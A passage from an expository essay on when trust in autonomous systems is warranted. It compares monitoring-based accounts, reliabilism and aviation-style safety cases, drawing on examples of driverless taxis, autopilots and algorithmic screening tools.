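The account has trouble with the saver's case. Trading programs plausibly stay in use because they make money for the firms that run them. If making money is their function, a program that earns steady profits could count as trustworthy even if it makes price collapses more likely. Simion and Kelp might reply that exchanges also tolerate these programs because they make shares easier to buy and sell, which gives the programs a function that benefits savers. But whether a program counts as trustworthy would then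 depend on a disputed piece of economic history. A new kind of program would have no such history, so its function could come only from its designers' intentions.

### Trust as not checking

Other philosophers, such as Nguyen in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, hold that to trust something is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold. People trust the ground in the same way, though they may stop after an earthquake. This kind of trust is a general disposition not to question, so a moment of doubt doesn't end it.

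Nguyen agrees with Baier that a sense of betrayal is a sign of trust, but thinks that objects can also betray us, much as our own shaking hands or failing memory can. They do so when we have made them part of how we act and they fail in that role. This doesn't make an object such as a rope open to moral criticism, and Nguyen presents this as only one form of trust, alongside trust in people.

One objection is that trust in a rope is really trust in its manufacturer. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope wants to know whether it is still sound after all that use, which the manufacturer's good intentions don't settle. The same could be said of a taxi whose sensors have been through several winters.

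Taddeo, Loi and Ferrario focus on monitoring, the effort a person spends on checking a system and being ready to step in. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) credits Taddeo with the idea that trust is a property of reliance, much as speed is a property of a journey. In Taddeo's model, an agent that trusts more spends less effort on supervision. Loi and colleagues added a second factor, the gain a person expects from relying on the system, net of possible losses. Trust rises with this expected gain, which depends on how confident the person is that the system will succeed. Ferrario adopts this model and concludes that anyone who relies on a machine trusts it to some degree.

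Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses a program to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues get equally good results, accepting the program's answer when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. But Bob studies the manual, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and asks an engineer to build him a special interface. His colleagues check much less, so they trust the program more.

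Zanotti and colleagues question whether a lack of monitoring is enough to turn reliance into trust. They think the answer depends largely on which account of trust one already holds. People also sometimes seem to trust someone while still checking up on them, and *Making Trust Safe for AI?* attributes such cases to Gordon.

### Trust or helplessness

The passenger, the pedestrian and the saver do very little monitoring. They would do little even if they were terrified, because they have no access to the cockpit, the taxi's software or the trading programs. Their lack of monitoring therefore doesn't show that they trust these machines deeply. A satisfactory account of trust has to distinguish trusting a machine from being unable to monitor it.

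Nguyen can distinguish trust from reliance in some cases by what people pay attention to. A trail runner who must cross a wooden bridge, and tests it carefully as she goes, relies on the bridge without trusting it. The same is true of a pedestrian who watches the taxi nervously all the way across the road. But after five years of crossing in front of taxis, she may stop thinking about them because worrying never helped. Her attitude is then as unquestioning as the climber's, although she has no better grounds for it than before.

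Ferrario and Loi distinguish simple trust, which is relying on something without monitoring it and without any belief about its trustworthiness, from paradigmatic trust, in which the person also believes that it is trustworthy. Paradigmatic trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes the belief and the belief causes the person to monitor less. They describe a doctor who has read about a program's good test results and rightly believes that it is trustworthy. He wants to supervise it or test its outputs but is not free to. He lacks warranted paradigmatic trust because his belief is not what keeps him from monitoring the program.

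This separates trust from helplessness, but perhaps too strictly. David cannot monitor the autopilot either, so his knowledge of accident rates is not the reason he doesn't. Taken literally, the requirement would mean that he lacks warranted trust, despite his good evidence. A natural fix is to consider what people would do if they could monitor. Suppose the airline put a live display of the autopilot's readings at every seat. David might glance at it and go back to his book, while a passenger who had only been resigned to the flight might watch it all night. But one attraction of defining trust by monitoring is that researchers can measure how much people monitor. The fix weakens that advantage, because they cannot directly measure what people would do with a display that doesn't exist.

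Ferrario sets out three expectations for good reliance on AI. Reliance is appropriate if a person follows the system when it is right and her own judgement when it is wrong. Reliance is efficient if she does this without wasting time and effort, and calibrated if she relies on the system because she has correctly assessed its capabilities.

These expectations can solve part of the problem. Ferrario's model of trust includes confidence as well as monitoring, so Bob's trust can grow even if hospital rules oblige him to keep checking. A frightened pedestrian who cannot check anything may still have little trust, because she has little confidence. Calibration also explains what is wrong with relying on a machine only because there is no alternative, since that reliance is not based on the machine's capabilities. It is also useful to anyone who still has a choice, such as a pedestrian who can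 wait for the taxi to pass.

The expectations are much less help to someone with no choice. Bob can read the X-ray himself, but a passenger who doubts the autopilot cannot fall back on her own judgement, because she cannot fly the aircraft. Efficiency is misleading here because a helpless person spends no effort on monitoring. Calibrated reliance has to change with the system's capabilities, but a pedestrian who lives on a taxi route may have to cross the road whether the software gets better or worse. Ferrario prefers to calibrate reliance because it is easier to define and measure than trust, but this pedestrian can adjust only her confidence in the taxis.

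Jacovi and colleagues define trust as requiring both belief and the acceptance of vulnerability. When they apply this definition to loan applicants, they add the condition that the applicants have a choice about using the AI model. By that standard, a pedestrian with no other route may believe that the taxi will stop and still not trust it, because she is exposed to a risk she has not accepted.

*Making Trust Safe for AI?* warns that if machines cannot be objects of trust, people cannot distrust them either. Jacovi and colleagues consider well-founded distrust useful because it lets people use an imperfect system for some purposes and avoid it for others. An operator can act on distrust by switching the system off, but a pedestrian with good reason to distrust a driverless taxi may still have to cross in front of it.

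## The view that proven reliability is enough without explanation

Most people who depend on an autonomous system have to judge it by its behaviour, because they cannot follow its reasoning. On the view that proven reliability is enough, their trust can be just as warranted as if they could. If a driverless taxi very rarely fails to stop for people under stated conditions, a pedestrian can have good reason to trust it even though nobody, including its engineers, can say how the software recognises a person.

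### Justified belief without an explanation

The view comes from reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. A woman who spots her sister across a crowded station is justified in believing it is her sister, even though she can't explain how she tells one face from another.

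One success doesn't make a process reliable. In Goldman's example, a bad espresso machine may produce a good cup by luck, but only a reliable one makes it likely that the next cup will be good too.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies the theory to computer simulations and calls this computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

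Durán and Formanek need such a theory because simulations are opaque. A large weather simulation carries out far more steps than anyone could check. The computer may discard intermediate values as soon as it has used them, and even a complete record would take more than a lifetime to read. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast. They reject that conclusion, which would undermine the use of simulations in science and engineering. The justification must therefore come from outside the calculation. A sceptic could instead stop believing forecasts, but few people would.

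Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman did. On Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer has no evidence that the process that produced it is reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods they use to check a simulation. Suppose a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is meant to start with residents placed at random. If the program that places them doesn't do so at random, nobody should trust the results, however carefully the researchers checked everything else. Each check needs support from some other reliable method, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

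*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. Durán means a tendency across a suitable range of cases, including cases that haven't happened, rather than a count of past successes. A driverless taxi that had only encountered pedestrians in dry weather could have a perfect record and still be unreliable in a city where it often rains.

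### Evidence of reliability

Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán lists three kinds of evidence for it, which he calls reliability indicators.

- Technical performance covers how well developers built and tested the algorithm, including its error rates, the quality of its data and its tolerance of changed conditions.
- Scientific practice covers whether the algorithm fits what experts know about its subject.
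- The social construction of reliability covers what happens when other people debate the algorithm's outputs, test them and try to repeat them.

Durán thinks technical performance is necessary but not sufficient. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features alone. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, as it should if the method did not produce the original result by accident. Yet Durán denies that the program's classification would justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the program did not take into account.

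This case is awkward for a theory that rests on reliability, because a reliabilist would seem to have to believe the program if it really could pick out criminals among strangers 95 times in 100. The best reply is that Wu and Zhang showed only that the program could sort one collection of photographs. Durán doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied one. If that reply is right, knowing the subject is important because it helps people judge whether a test result will hold for new cases.

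The third kind of indicator was useful in the case of BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical research for possible drugs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles. The team largely agreed and accepted limits on who should receive the drug, and research on it continued.

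### One autopilot function

Altitude hold is the part of an autopilot that keeps an aircraft at a chosen height. It estimates height from the air pressure outside and moves the control surfaces to correct any drift.

Durán and Formanek distinguish verification, in which engineers check whether the code correctly carries out the intended equations, from validation, in which engineers check whether the results match the world. For instance, they might compare the heights that a simulation predicts with heights from test flights. Engineers can also use robustness analysis, building several simulations on different assumptions to see whether they all give the same answer. Durán and Formanek describe two quite different models of an epidemic in Italy that agreed closely on when it would peak, though one predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would catch the disease. The agreement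 gave researchers more reason to believe the predicted timing than the predicted size.

The history of similar systems, including their failures, is also evidence. Durán's example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to stop an overdose when the software failed. Engineers reviewing altitude hold would look for the same weaknesses.

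Experts can catch problems that these checks miss. If ice or tape seals the openings through which the aircraft senses outside pressure, the measured height stops changing, so altitude hold detects no drift to correct even while the aircraft climbs or sinks. Testing the software with correct pressure readings will never reveal this, but a pilot or mechanic would think of it. Other engineers can also repeat the tests, and pilots can report odd behaviour in service.

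If all of these results are good, a passenger's trust in altitude hold could be warranted even if no one explains its corrections to her. But suppose the simulations look excellent while several pilots report that the aircraft oscillates up and down in turbulence. Durán and Formanek generally rank verification and validation above expert opinion, but they make exceptions and give no way to measure how much more weight verification and validation should get. Durán says that the weight of each indicator depends on the context, which is probably true but leaves the engineers to decide how much weight to give each one.

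### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses the history of medicine to defend a similar position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise moods for decades, though how it works is still uncertain. In both cases they had evidence that the treatment helped. London argues that doctors should treat diagnostic programs the same way, and that choosing a less accurate program because it is easier to explain could harm patients.

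Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors once gave survivors drugs that suppressed them, expecting to prevent deaths. It took a large placebo-controlled trial in the late 1980s to show that two of these drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular beats.

London's argument makes it hard to insist that trust always needs an explanation, since few people would give up aspirin for lack of one. But it supports trust in driverless taxis only if the evidence for them is as good as the evidence for a drug. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug by chance so that they can compare similar groups of patients. A taxi company chooses where its cars drive, so a low injury rate may be partly due to wide roads and good weather. Pedestrians also have no say in whether the company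 runs its cars on their street, while patients can usually refuse a drug or stop taking it if they feel worse.

Researchers kept studying how aspirin works after they knew that it did. In the 1970s they found that it blocks the production of certain hormone-like substances, which explained both why it relieves pain and why it irritates the stomach. Evidence that a treatment works on average is enough to start using it, but knowing the mechanism can help doctors predict whom it will harm.

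### Telling the operator how reliable a machine is

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, defend reliability through the debate about trust. They agree with Ryan that machines cannot be morally trustworthy, and add that moral trustworthiness would not help much anyway. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child mistreatment to help child-welfare staff decide whether to investigate. Above a certain score an investigation is mandatory, and below it a human screener decides. If a person of perfect moral character produced the scores instead, the screener would still not know which were accurate, because a person can be good without knowing which facts predict harm to a child.

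Dorsch and Deroy think moral trust is useful when someone has no record of competence. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time because you know they will be careful. A machine-learning tool doesn't need this kind of trust, since its developers can test it on cases where they already know the answer.

On their account, the screener needs a second number that measures how reliable the first one is. A score of 18 out of 20 with 80 per cent confidence deserves more weight than the same score with 20 per cent confidence.

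The proposal runs together two different quantities. One of the numbers Dorsch and Deroy suggest is the F1-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag) with recall (the share of deserving cases that the tool flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A tool with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1-score of 0.72. This score measures performance over a whole set of test cases, so it is the same for every family. To know how far to rely on the tool for one family, the screener needs an estimate of its reliability in that case. Dorsch and Deroy mention that some algorithms produce such estimates, and their proposal is much more convincing if the screener gets them.

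Dorsch and Deroy are less opposed to explanation than they first appear. They write in their subtitle that communicating reliability is enough, but they also want the tool to give reasons for its confidence. For example, it might cite a parent's recent drug charges and show how far its confidence would drop without them.

The screener receives all this information, but the family does not. Displaying a confidence figure on the taxi's windscreen would not help a pedestrian, because she could not interpret it in the second she has to decide. But she could benefit if the taxi slowed down whenever the figure was low for whether a shape ahead was a person.

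### What a pedestrian can find out

Reliabilism applies more directly to a researcher using a simulation than to a pedestrian in front of a taxi. The researcher's belief comes from the simulation, so whether it is justified depends on whether the simulation is reliable. The pedestrian's belief that the taxi will stop comes from what she has seen, read and heard, not from the taxi's software. Ben, who judged taxis by their paintwork, used an unreliable method, so a reliabilist can call his belief unjustified even if the taxi is very reliable. For the pedestrian's belief to be justified, she needs a reliable source of information about the taxi as well as a reliable taxi.

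Such sources may be scarce. The operator holds most of the test results and can publish only the flattering ones. Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which a few available indicators have too much influence on how reliable a system seems. If a company releases its collision rate but not how often its staff had to take control, even a careful reader may misjudge the system's reliability.

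A reliabilist can answer that almost all knowledge is second-hand. Durán points out that no single person checks a whole algorithm, because each specialist uses methods that others have tested. Likewise, people cross bridges without reading the load calculations, and nobody thinks them foolish. This reply succeeds if the pedestrian's informants are competent and honest, but a good taxi doesn't make its operator's advertisement a reliable source.

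### Reliable in which cases, and for whom

Suppose a self-driving taxi fails to detect 1 in 100,000 pedestrians overall, but 1 in 500 wheelchair users after dark. A wheelchair user crossing at night belongs to both groups, and to many others, such as people crossing that street that month in a red coat. This is an example of what philosophers call the generality problem. Every event belongs to many classes, a process may be reliable in some and not in others, and reliabilism alone provides no way to choose which class counts.

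The usual solution is to choose classes by the factors that affect failure. Darkness and the outline of a wheelchair plausibly change what a camera can detect, and the month probably doesn't. The wheelchair user should therefore use the figure of 1 in 500. Durán accepts that algorithms may be only "locally reliable". His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Despite its success in the United States, only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors. But someone has to suspect that a factor matters before testing it separately, and narrow classes contain fewer cases to learn from.

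A system's good average record is also little help to the person whose case it gets wrong. Durán and Pozzi imagine a diagnostic program that nearly always agrees with cancer specialists but tells one patient with cancer that she is healthy. The program is still reliable on the reliabilist account, and Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors may keep relying on it.

Specialists miss cancers too, so demanding a program that never errs would be unreasonable. The doctors need to know whether the mistake was a one-off or the program regularly misses tumours of that kind. If it does, its errors will fall repeatedly on the same small group of patients while its average accuracy hardly changes.

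An overall error rate can also hide which errors a system makes. Imagine that 1,000 people step out in front of each of two models of taxi. The first model misses one person and brakes unnecessarily nine times, while the second misses nine and brakes unnecessarily once. Each makes ten errors, and both have an F1-score of about 0.995. Riders may prefer the second model because its journeys are smoother, but it is nine times as likely to miss a pedestrian.

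Reliabilists can deal with this by reporting the two kinds of error separately. They still need to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid missing one pedestrian, and more testing cannot settle that. Durán says the relevance of an indicator depends partly on the values and goals at stake. For a taxi, those could be the company's, the riders' or the pedestrians', and his theory doesn't specify whose should prevail.

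### Whether explanations help people judge a machine

If explanations reliably helped people tell a machine's good outputs from its bad ones, they would add a justification for trust that a reliability figure cannot provide. Researchers have tested this mainly on people who receive advice from a program and make the final decision themselves.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which a program was about as accurate as an unaided person, which meant each could correct the other's mistakes. Some participants saw only the program's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the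 answer. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the program 84 per cent. People who saw its answer and confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations written by a human expert did no better. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the program's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved people's accuracy when the program was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the program's mistakes there were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less.

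Earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the program in those studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with help, while the program alone spotted them 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made people agree with such a program would raise their score, whether or not they understood the program. Letting the program decide alone would have raised the score further, as a reliabilist might have predicted.

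Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested the kind of confidence score that Dorsch and Deroy recommend. They asked 72 people to predict from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 65 per cent of the time without help, and the program was right 75 per cent of the time. Those who saw the program's confidence calibrated their trust better, following it more often when its confidence was high. Their final decisions were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because people struggled with the same cases as the program. Dorsch and Deroy cite this experiment as evidence that such scores improve accuracy, but it did not find that. In a follow-up with nine people, Zhang and colleagues showed explanations instead and found no effect on trust or accuracy, though with so few participants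 a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

Recent results are mixed on how well people distinguish good AI advice from bad. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on a low-confidence subset of 122 items, people adopted a model's suggestions 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows that people may distinguish good advice from bad only weakly. By contrast, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), summarising earlier research, reports that explanations contrasting an answer with its alternatives make people less likely to over-rely on advice but more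 likely to reject good advice.

There is fairly strong evidence that explanations don't reliably improve people's judgement, but weaker evidence on whether better explanations could. The evidence also comes from people who, like the screener but unlike the family, could overrule the machine. If an explanation persuades a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, her patient bears the consequences.

### Explanations for affected people and for engineers

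People affected by a decision usually want to know what made the difference. A rejected mortgage applicant, for example, may hope to improve her score. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that explanations good enough for such purposes are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to extract from automated systems. Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead, which fits well with reliabilism.

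An explanation is less useful to a pedestrian than to a mortgage applicant. Suppose a pedestrian learns after a collision with a driverless taxi that its software misclassified her and her umbrella as a roadside sign. She could stop carrying an umbrella, but she still wouldn't know what other errors the software makes. The explanation gives her little reason to trust the next taxi, though she may still be owed an explanation.

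Engineers can do much more with explanations. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that explanations can reveal a system's faults as well as support its correct outputs, and that research has concentrated on the second use. In one well-known demonstration, an explanation revealed that a program for recognising huskies was relying on snow in the background, a fault that a high score on snowy photographs would have hidden.

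Durán describes a more serious case, in which a program that predicted which pneumonia patients were in danger rated those with asthma as low-risk. This was accurate for the hospital records it was trained on, because doctors had given those patients more intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home might have discharged patients who needed that care to survive. Researchers noticed the problem because a second program, trained on the same records, produced rules that they could read. Testing the first program on more records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed that it was accurate.

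Durán and Pozzi raise a problem with relying on such explanations. Engineers often get them from another program, which may itself be wrong, and a third program used to explain the second could be wrong too. But engineers can test the explanations they get. Suppose the explanation is that a taxi detects pedestrians partly by the white stripes of the crossing. Engineers can film the same people on a road without stripes. If detection gets worse, they have found a fault, however unreliable the explaining program is, and if nothing changes, they can look for faults elsewhere.

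Engineers can use an explanation in this way to decide what to test, and the test provides the warrant. A reliabilist can accept that without changing the theory, but it weakens the claim that explanation is unnecessary. Without the hint about the stripes, the engineers might have tested only at marked crossings and learned of the fault when a taxi hit someone on an unmarked road. Investigators can also use explanations after a collision to work out whether it was a rare coincidence or the result of a fault that will injure other people. The pedestrian benefits from this work even if she never reads it, provided the operator corrects the faults that the engineers and investigators find.

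## The view that trust needs a reviewed argument for safety

A driverless taxi has no operating record on the day it first carries passengers, but it can injure pedestrians as badly that day as on any later one. Safety engineers therefore want grounds for trust before anyone is exposed to the risk. On this view, trust in a system is warranted only if someone has argued from evidence that it is safe, and independent reviewers have tried and failed to refute the argument.

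Safety engineers want the argument to explain why failures will stay rare, which a failure-free record doesn't do. A reliabilist could treat the argument as just one more indicator of reliability. *System Design and Analysis* (1988), guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since replaced, covers when engineers may assume that a part will never fail in a particular way. A service record without such a failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". The engineers also need reasons that any experienced person would find obvious.

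### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

Aircraft makers start by listing failure conditions, the dangerous states that faults can put an aircraft in, such as an autopilot pushing the nose down near the ground. They then rank them by severity. Under the FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), more severe conditions must be rarer. The ranking also determines how rigorous developers must be with any software that could cause the condition.

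| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
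| Minor | Some discomfort or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.

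The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, shows that the target fits a fleet of about 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. If all 100 conditions occurred as often as the target allows, this fleet would have about one catastrophe in its lifetime. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft flying the same hours would have about 50. The FAA keeps the old figures because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and it says they are not goals for the accident rate.

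The FAA generally does not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe by itself, however improbable the fault is, so meeting the probability target isn't enough. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and make the aircraft able to survive the failure. The main techniques of this approach, called fail-safe design, include backup systems, separation between systems, warnings to the crew and regular checks for hidden faults.

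Backups can make a catastrophe extremely unlikely if the failures are independent. For example, if two height sensors each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But that calculation doesn't hold if ice can block both sensors at once. The FAA therefore counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

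The calculation also leaves out the pilots' mistakes, because the FAA doesn't think anyone can reliably estimate how likely they are. If the crew would recognise a warning and have time to respond, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly. So passengers also depend on the crew responding correctly, and the one-in-a-billion figure doesn't measure how likely that is.

### Why the software rules grade the work

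Software fails in the same way whenever it gets the same inputs under the same conditions, as DASA, Australia's defence aviation regulator, explains, rather than wearing out like a sensor. The FAA said in its 1988 guidance that it was not feasible to work out the number or kind of errors left in a finished program. Complex programs have too many possible states for developers to test them all, and no practical amount of testing could confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Regulators therefore grade how carefully developers build and check the software.

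The main rules are in DO-178C, which the aviation standards body RTCA completed in 2011. It sets objectives for each software level. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this work, counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B and 62 at Level C. At Level A, someone independent of the developers must meet 33 of the objectives, compared with 8 at Level C.

Developers must write down what the software should do, trace each requirement to the code and the tests, review the results and control every later change. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose altitude hold corrects the aircraft's height only if the autopilot is on and the pressure reading is valid. Testing this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true. Because engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements,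 any code that the tests never reach shows up as code that no requirement calls for.

It isn't obvious why more checking should mean a lower failure rate. Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, uses the idea of perfect software, meaning software that will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Imperfect software might fail, so:

P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

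Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and use random testing to show that it is still unlikely to fail. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on careful development to make imperfection unlikely. Each objective that developers meet should make perfection more likely.

Taken literally, this means that a Level A program must have less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Rushby doubts that the rules achieve this. He guessed from known incidents that recent flight software failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He thought that extensive testing of complete aircraft might account for much of that reliability, in which case the rules left about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a program contained a flaw.

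He also found that essentially all flight software failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178C mostly checks software against its requirements, so a program that correctly implements a faulty requirement can pass. Even so, Rushby wrote in 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that nobody had blamed a passenger crash on a software error.

DO-178C doesn't state why meeting its objectives should make software safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, tried to reconstruct the missing argument. They found it hard to tell what reasons connected the evidence to the conclusions. If a new kind of software made one of those reasons false, a developer could meet every objective without anyone noticing the problem.

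### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case puts the argument in writing. It starts with a main claim, such as "the taxi will stop for people at crossings", and breaks it down into smaller claims until engineers can support each one with evidence. At each step, an argument explains why the smaller claims or the evidence are enough to support the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a stricter version of the method that also records doubts, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a failed brake test when the claim is that a taxi's brakes work. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even though the claim may be true. An example is the discovery that engineers had tested the brakes on a different model.

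Proponents of this view want the smaller claims to guarantee the larger one wherever possible, because doubts are easy to miss in a step that is only persuasive. This often requires an extra claim that nothing has been left out. If engineers show that a taxi can handle five hazards, they must also give evidence that there are no others.

Evidence must also separate a true claim from a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true with how likely it would be if *c* were false:

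weight = [P(*e* if *c* is true) − P(*e* if *c* is false)] ÷ [P(*e* if *c* is true) + P(*e* if *c* is false)]

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that would look the same whether or not the claim is true, and negative for evidence against the claim. They would usually have engineers judge this roughly, without calculating a number.

### A safety case for one crossing

Suppose a company claims that its taxi, travelling at up to 50 kilometres an hour, will stop in time for anyone at a city's marked crossings, day or night, in dry weather or rain. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that such a claim also specify the software version and the acceptable level of risk. The company supports its claim with three smaller claims.

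| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software detects anyone on the crossing, or about to step onto it, from at least 30 metres away | It did so in all of 20,000 recorded approaches |
| The brakes engage within half a second of detection | Timing tests on the finished car |
| On a wet road, the brakes reduce the car's speed by at least 5 metres per second every second | Track tests |

At 50 kilometres an hour, the taxi covers about 7 metres before the brakes engage and another 19 metres while braking. It needs about 26 metres to stop, so detecting someone at 30 metres is early enough. The argument also needs the claim that nobody can step out unseen at a shorter distance. A parked van would make that claim false, so the taxi must slow down wherever something blocks its view.

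An independent reviewer asks how the engineers chose the 20,000 recordings and learns that they searched the taxis' logs for moments when the software had reported a person. The test therefore leaves out anyone the software missed completely. The result would look much the same whether the software missed nobody or one in 500 wheelchair users after dark, so it is almost no evidence against such misses. This doubt undercuts the first claim without showing that it is false.

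To repair the case, the company needs a record of pedestrians that doesn't depend on its software. It hires people to watch roadside camera footage, list everyone who crossed in front of a taxi, and compare the list with the taxis' logs. Suppose this check would come out clean 90 per cent of the time if the software were good enough, but only 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. A clean result would have a weight of 0.8.

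In the test, the software missed several wheelchair users after dark, so the first claim is false, and a better argument can't make it true. The company could stop running the taxis at night, but instead it adds a laser scanner with a simple program that brakes for any solid object on the crossing, whether or not the main software recognises it. The first claim is now that either the software or the scanner will detect the person in time, and the company has to test that too.

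The reviewer then asks whether a single electrical fault could disable both. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, a case isn't complete until its authors have refuted every doubt they can identify or accepted it as a remaining risk. But the company and its reviewers decide which risks to accept, and they may never use that crossing themselves.

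UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, applies this method to driverless cars. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the work on it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists it among the industry standards that promote safety cases. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark, such as a maximum number of injuries per million miles.

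It also calls for companies to keep checking the claims once the cars are on the road. Suppose the taxi company claimed that the scanner would need to step in at most once in 100,000 crossings, but it steps in 30 times in the first 100,000. Nobody has been hurt, but the claim is false, and the company has to find out why. A company that counted only injuries would learn of the problem much later.

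The method works less well for the saver. Rushby explains that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between parts that seemed separate. A trading firm could write a good safety case for its own program, but the orders of many firms together can cause a sudden fall in prices. No company is responsible for the whole market as Boeing or Airbus is for a whole aircraft, so it is unclear who would write a safety case for the market.

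### What machine learning breaks

Software that learns from examples undermines several parts of aviation's method. Nobody can write a complete requirement for what a person looks like, so engineers supply thousands of pictures instead, leaving no detailed requirement to trace to the code. The test rule for Level A also loses most of its value, because a typical image-recognition network does the same arithmetic on every picture and has few of the "if" conditions that the rule covers. A handful of pictures could satisfy the rule and reveal almost nothing about which people the network will fail to detect.

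The idea of possible perfection doesn't help either, because a program that recognises people in pictures will almost certainly make some mistakes. The first term in Rushby's formula is therefore 1, as in the nuclear case, and engineers have to show by testing that the mistakes are rare. Backups are also weaker, because two networks trained on the same pictures may miss the same wheelchair user.

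Safety cases also have a problem with systems that change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence, and people in charge of changes. AI strains all three assumptions, especially when AI tools produce some of the evidence or make changes faster than people can update the case.

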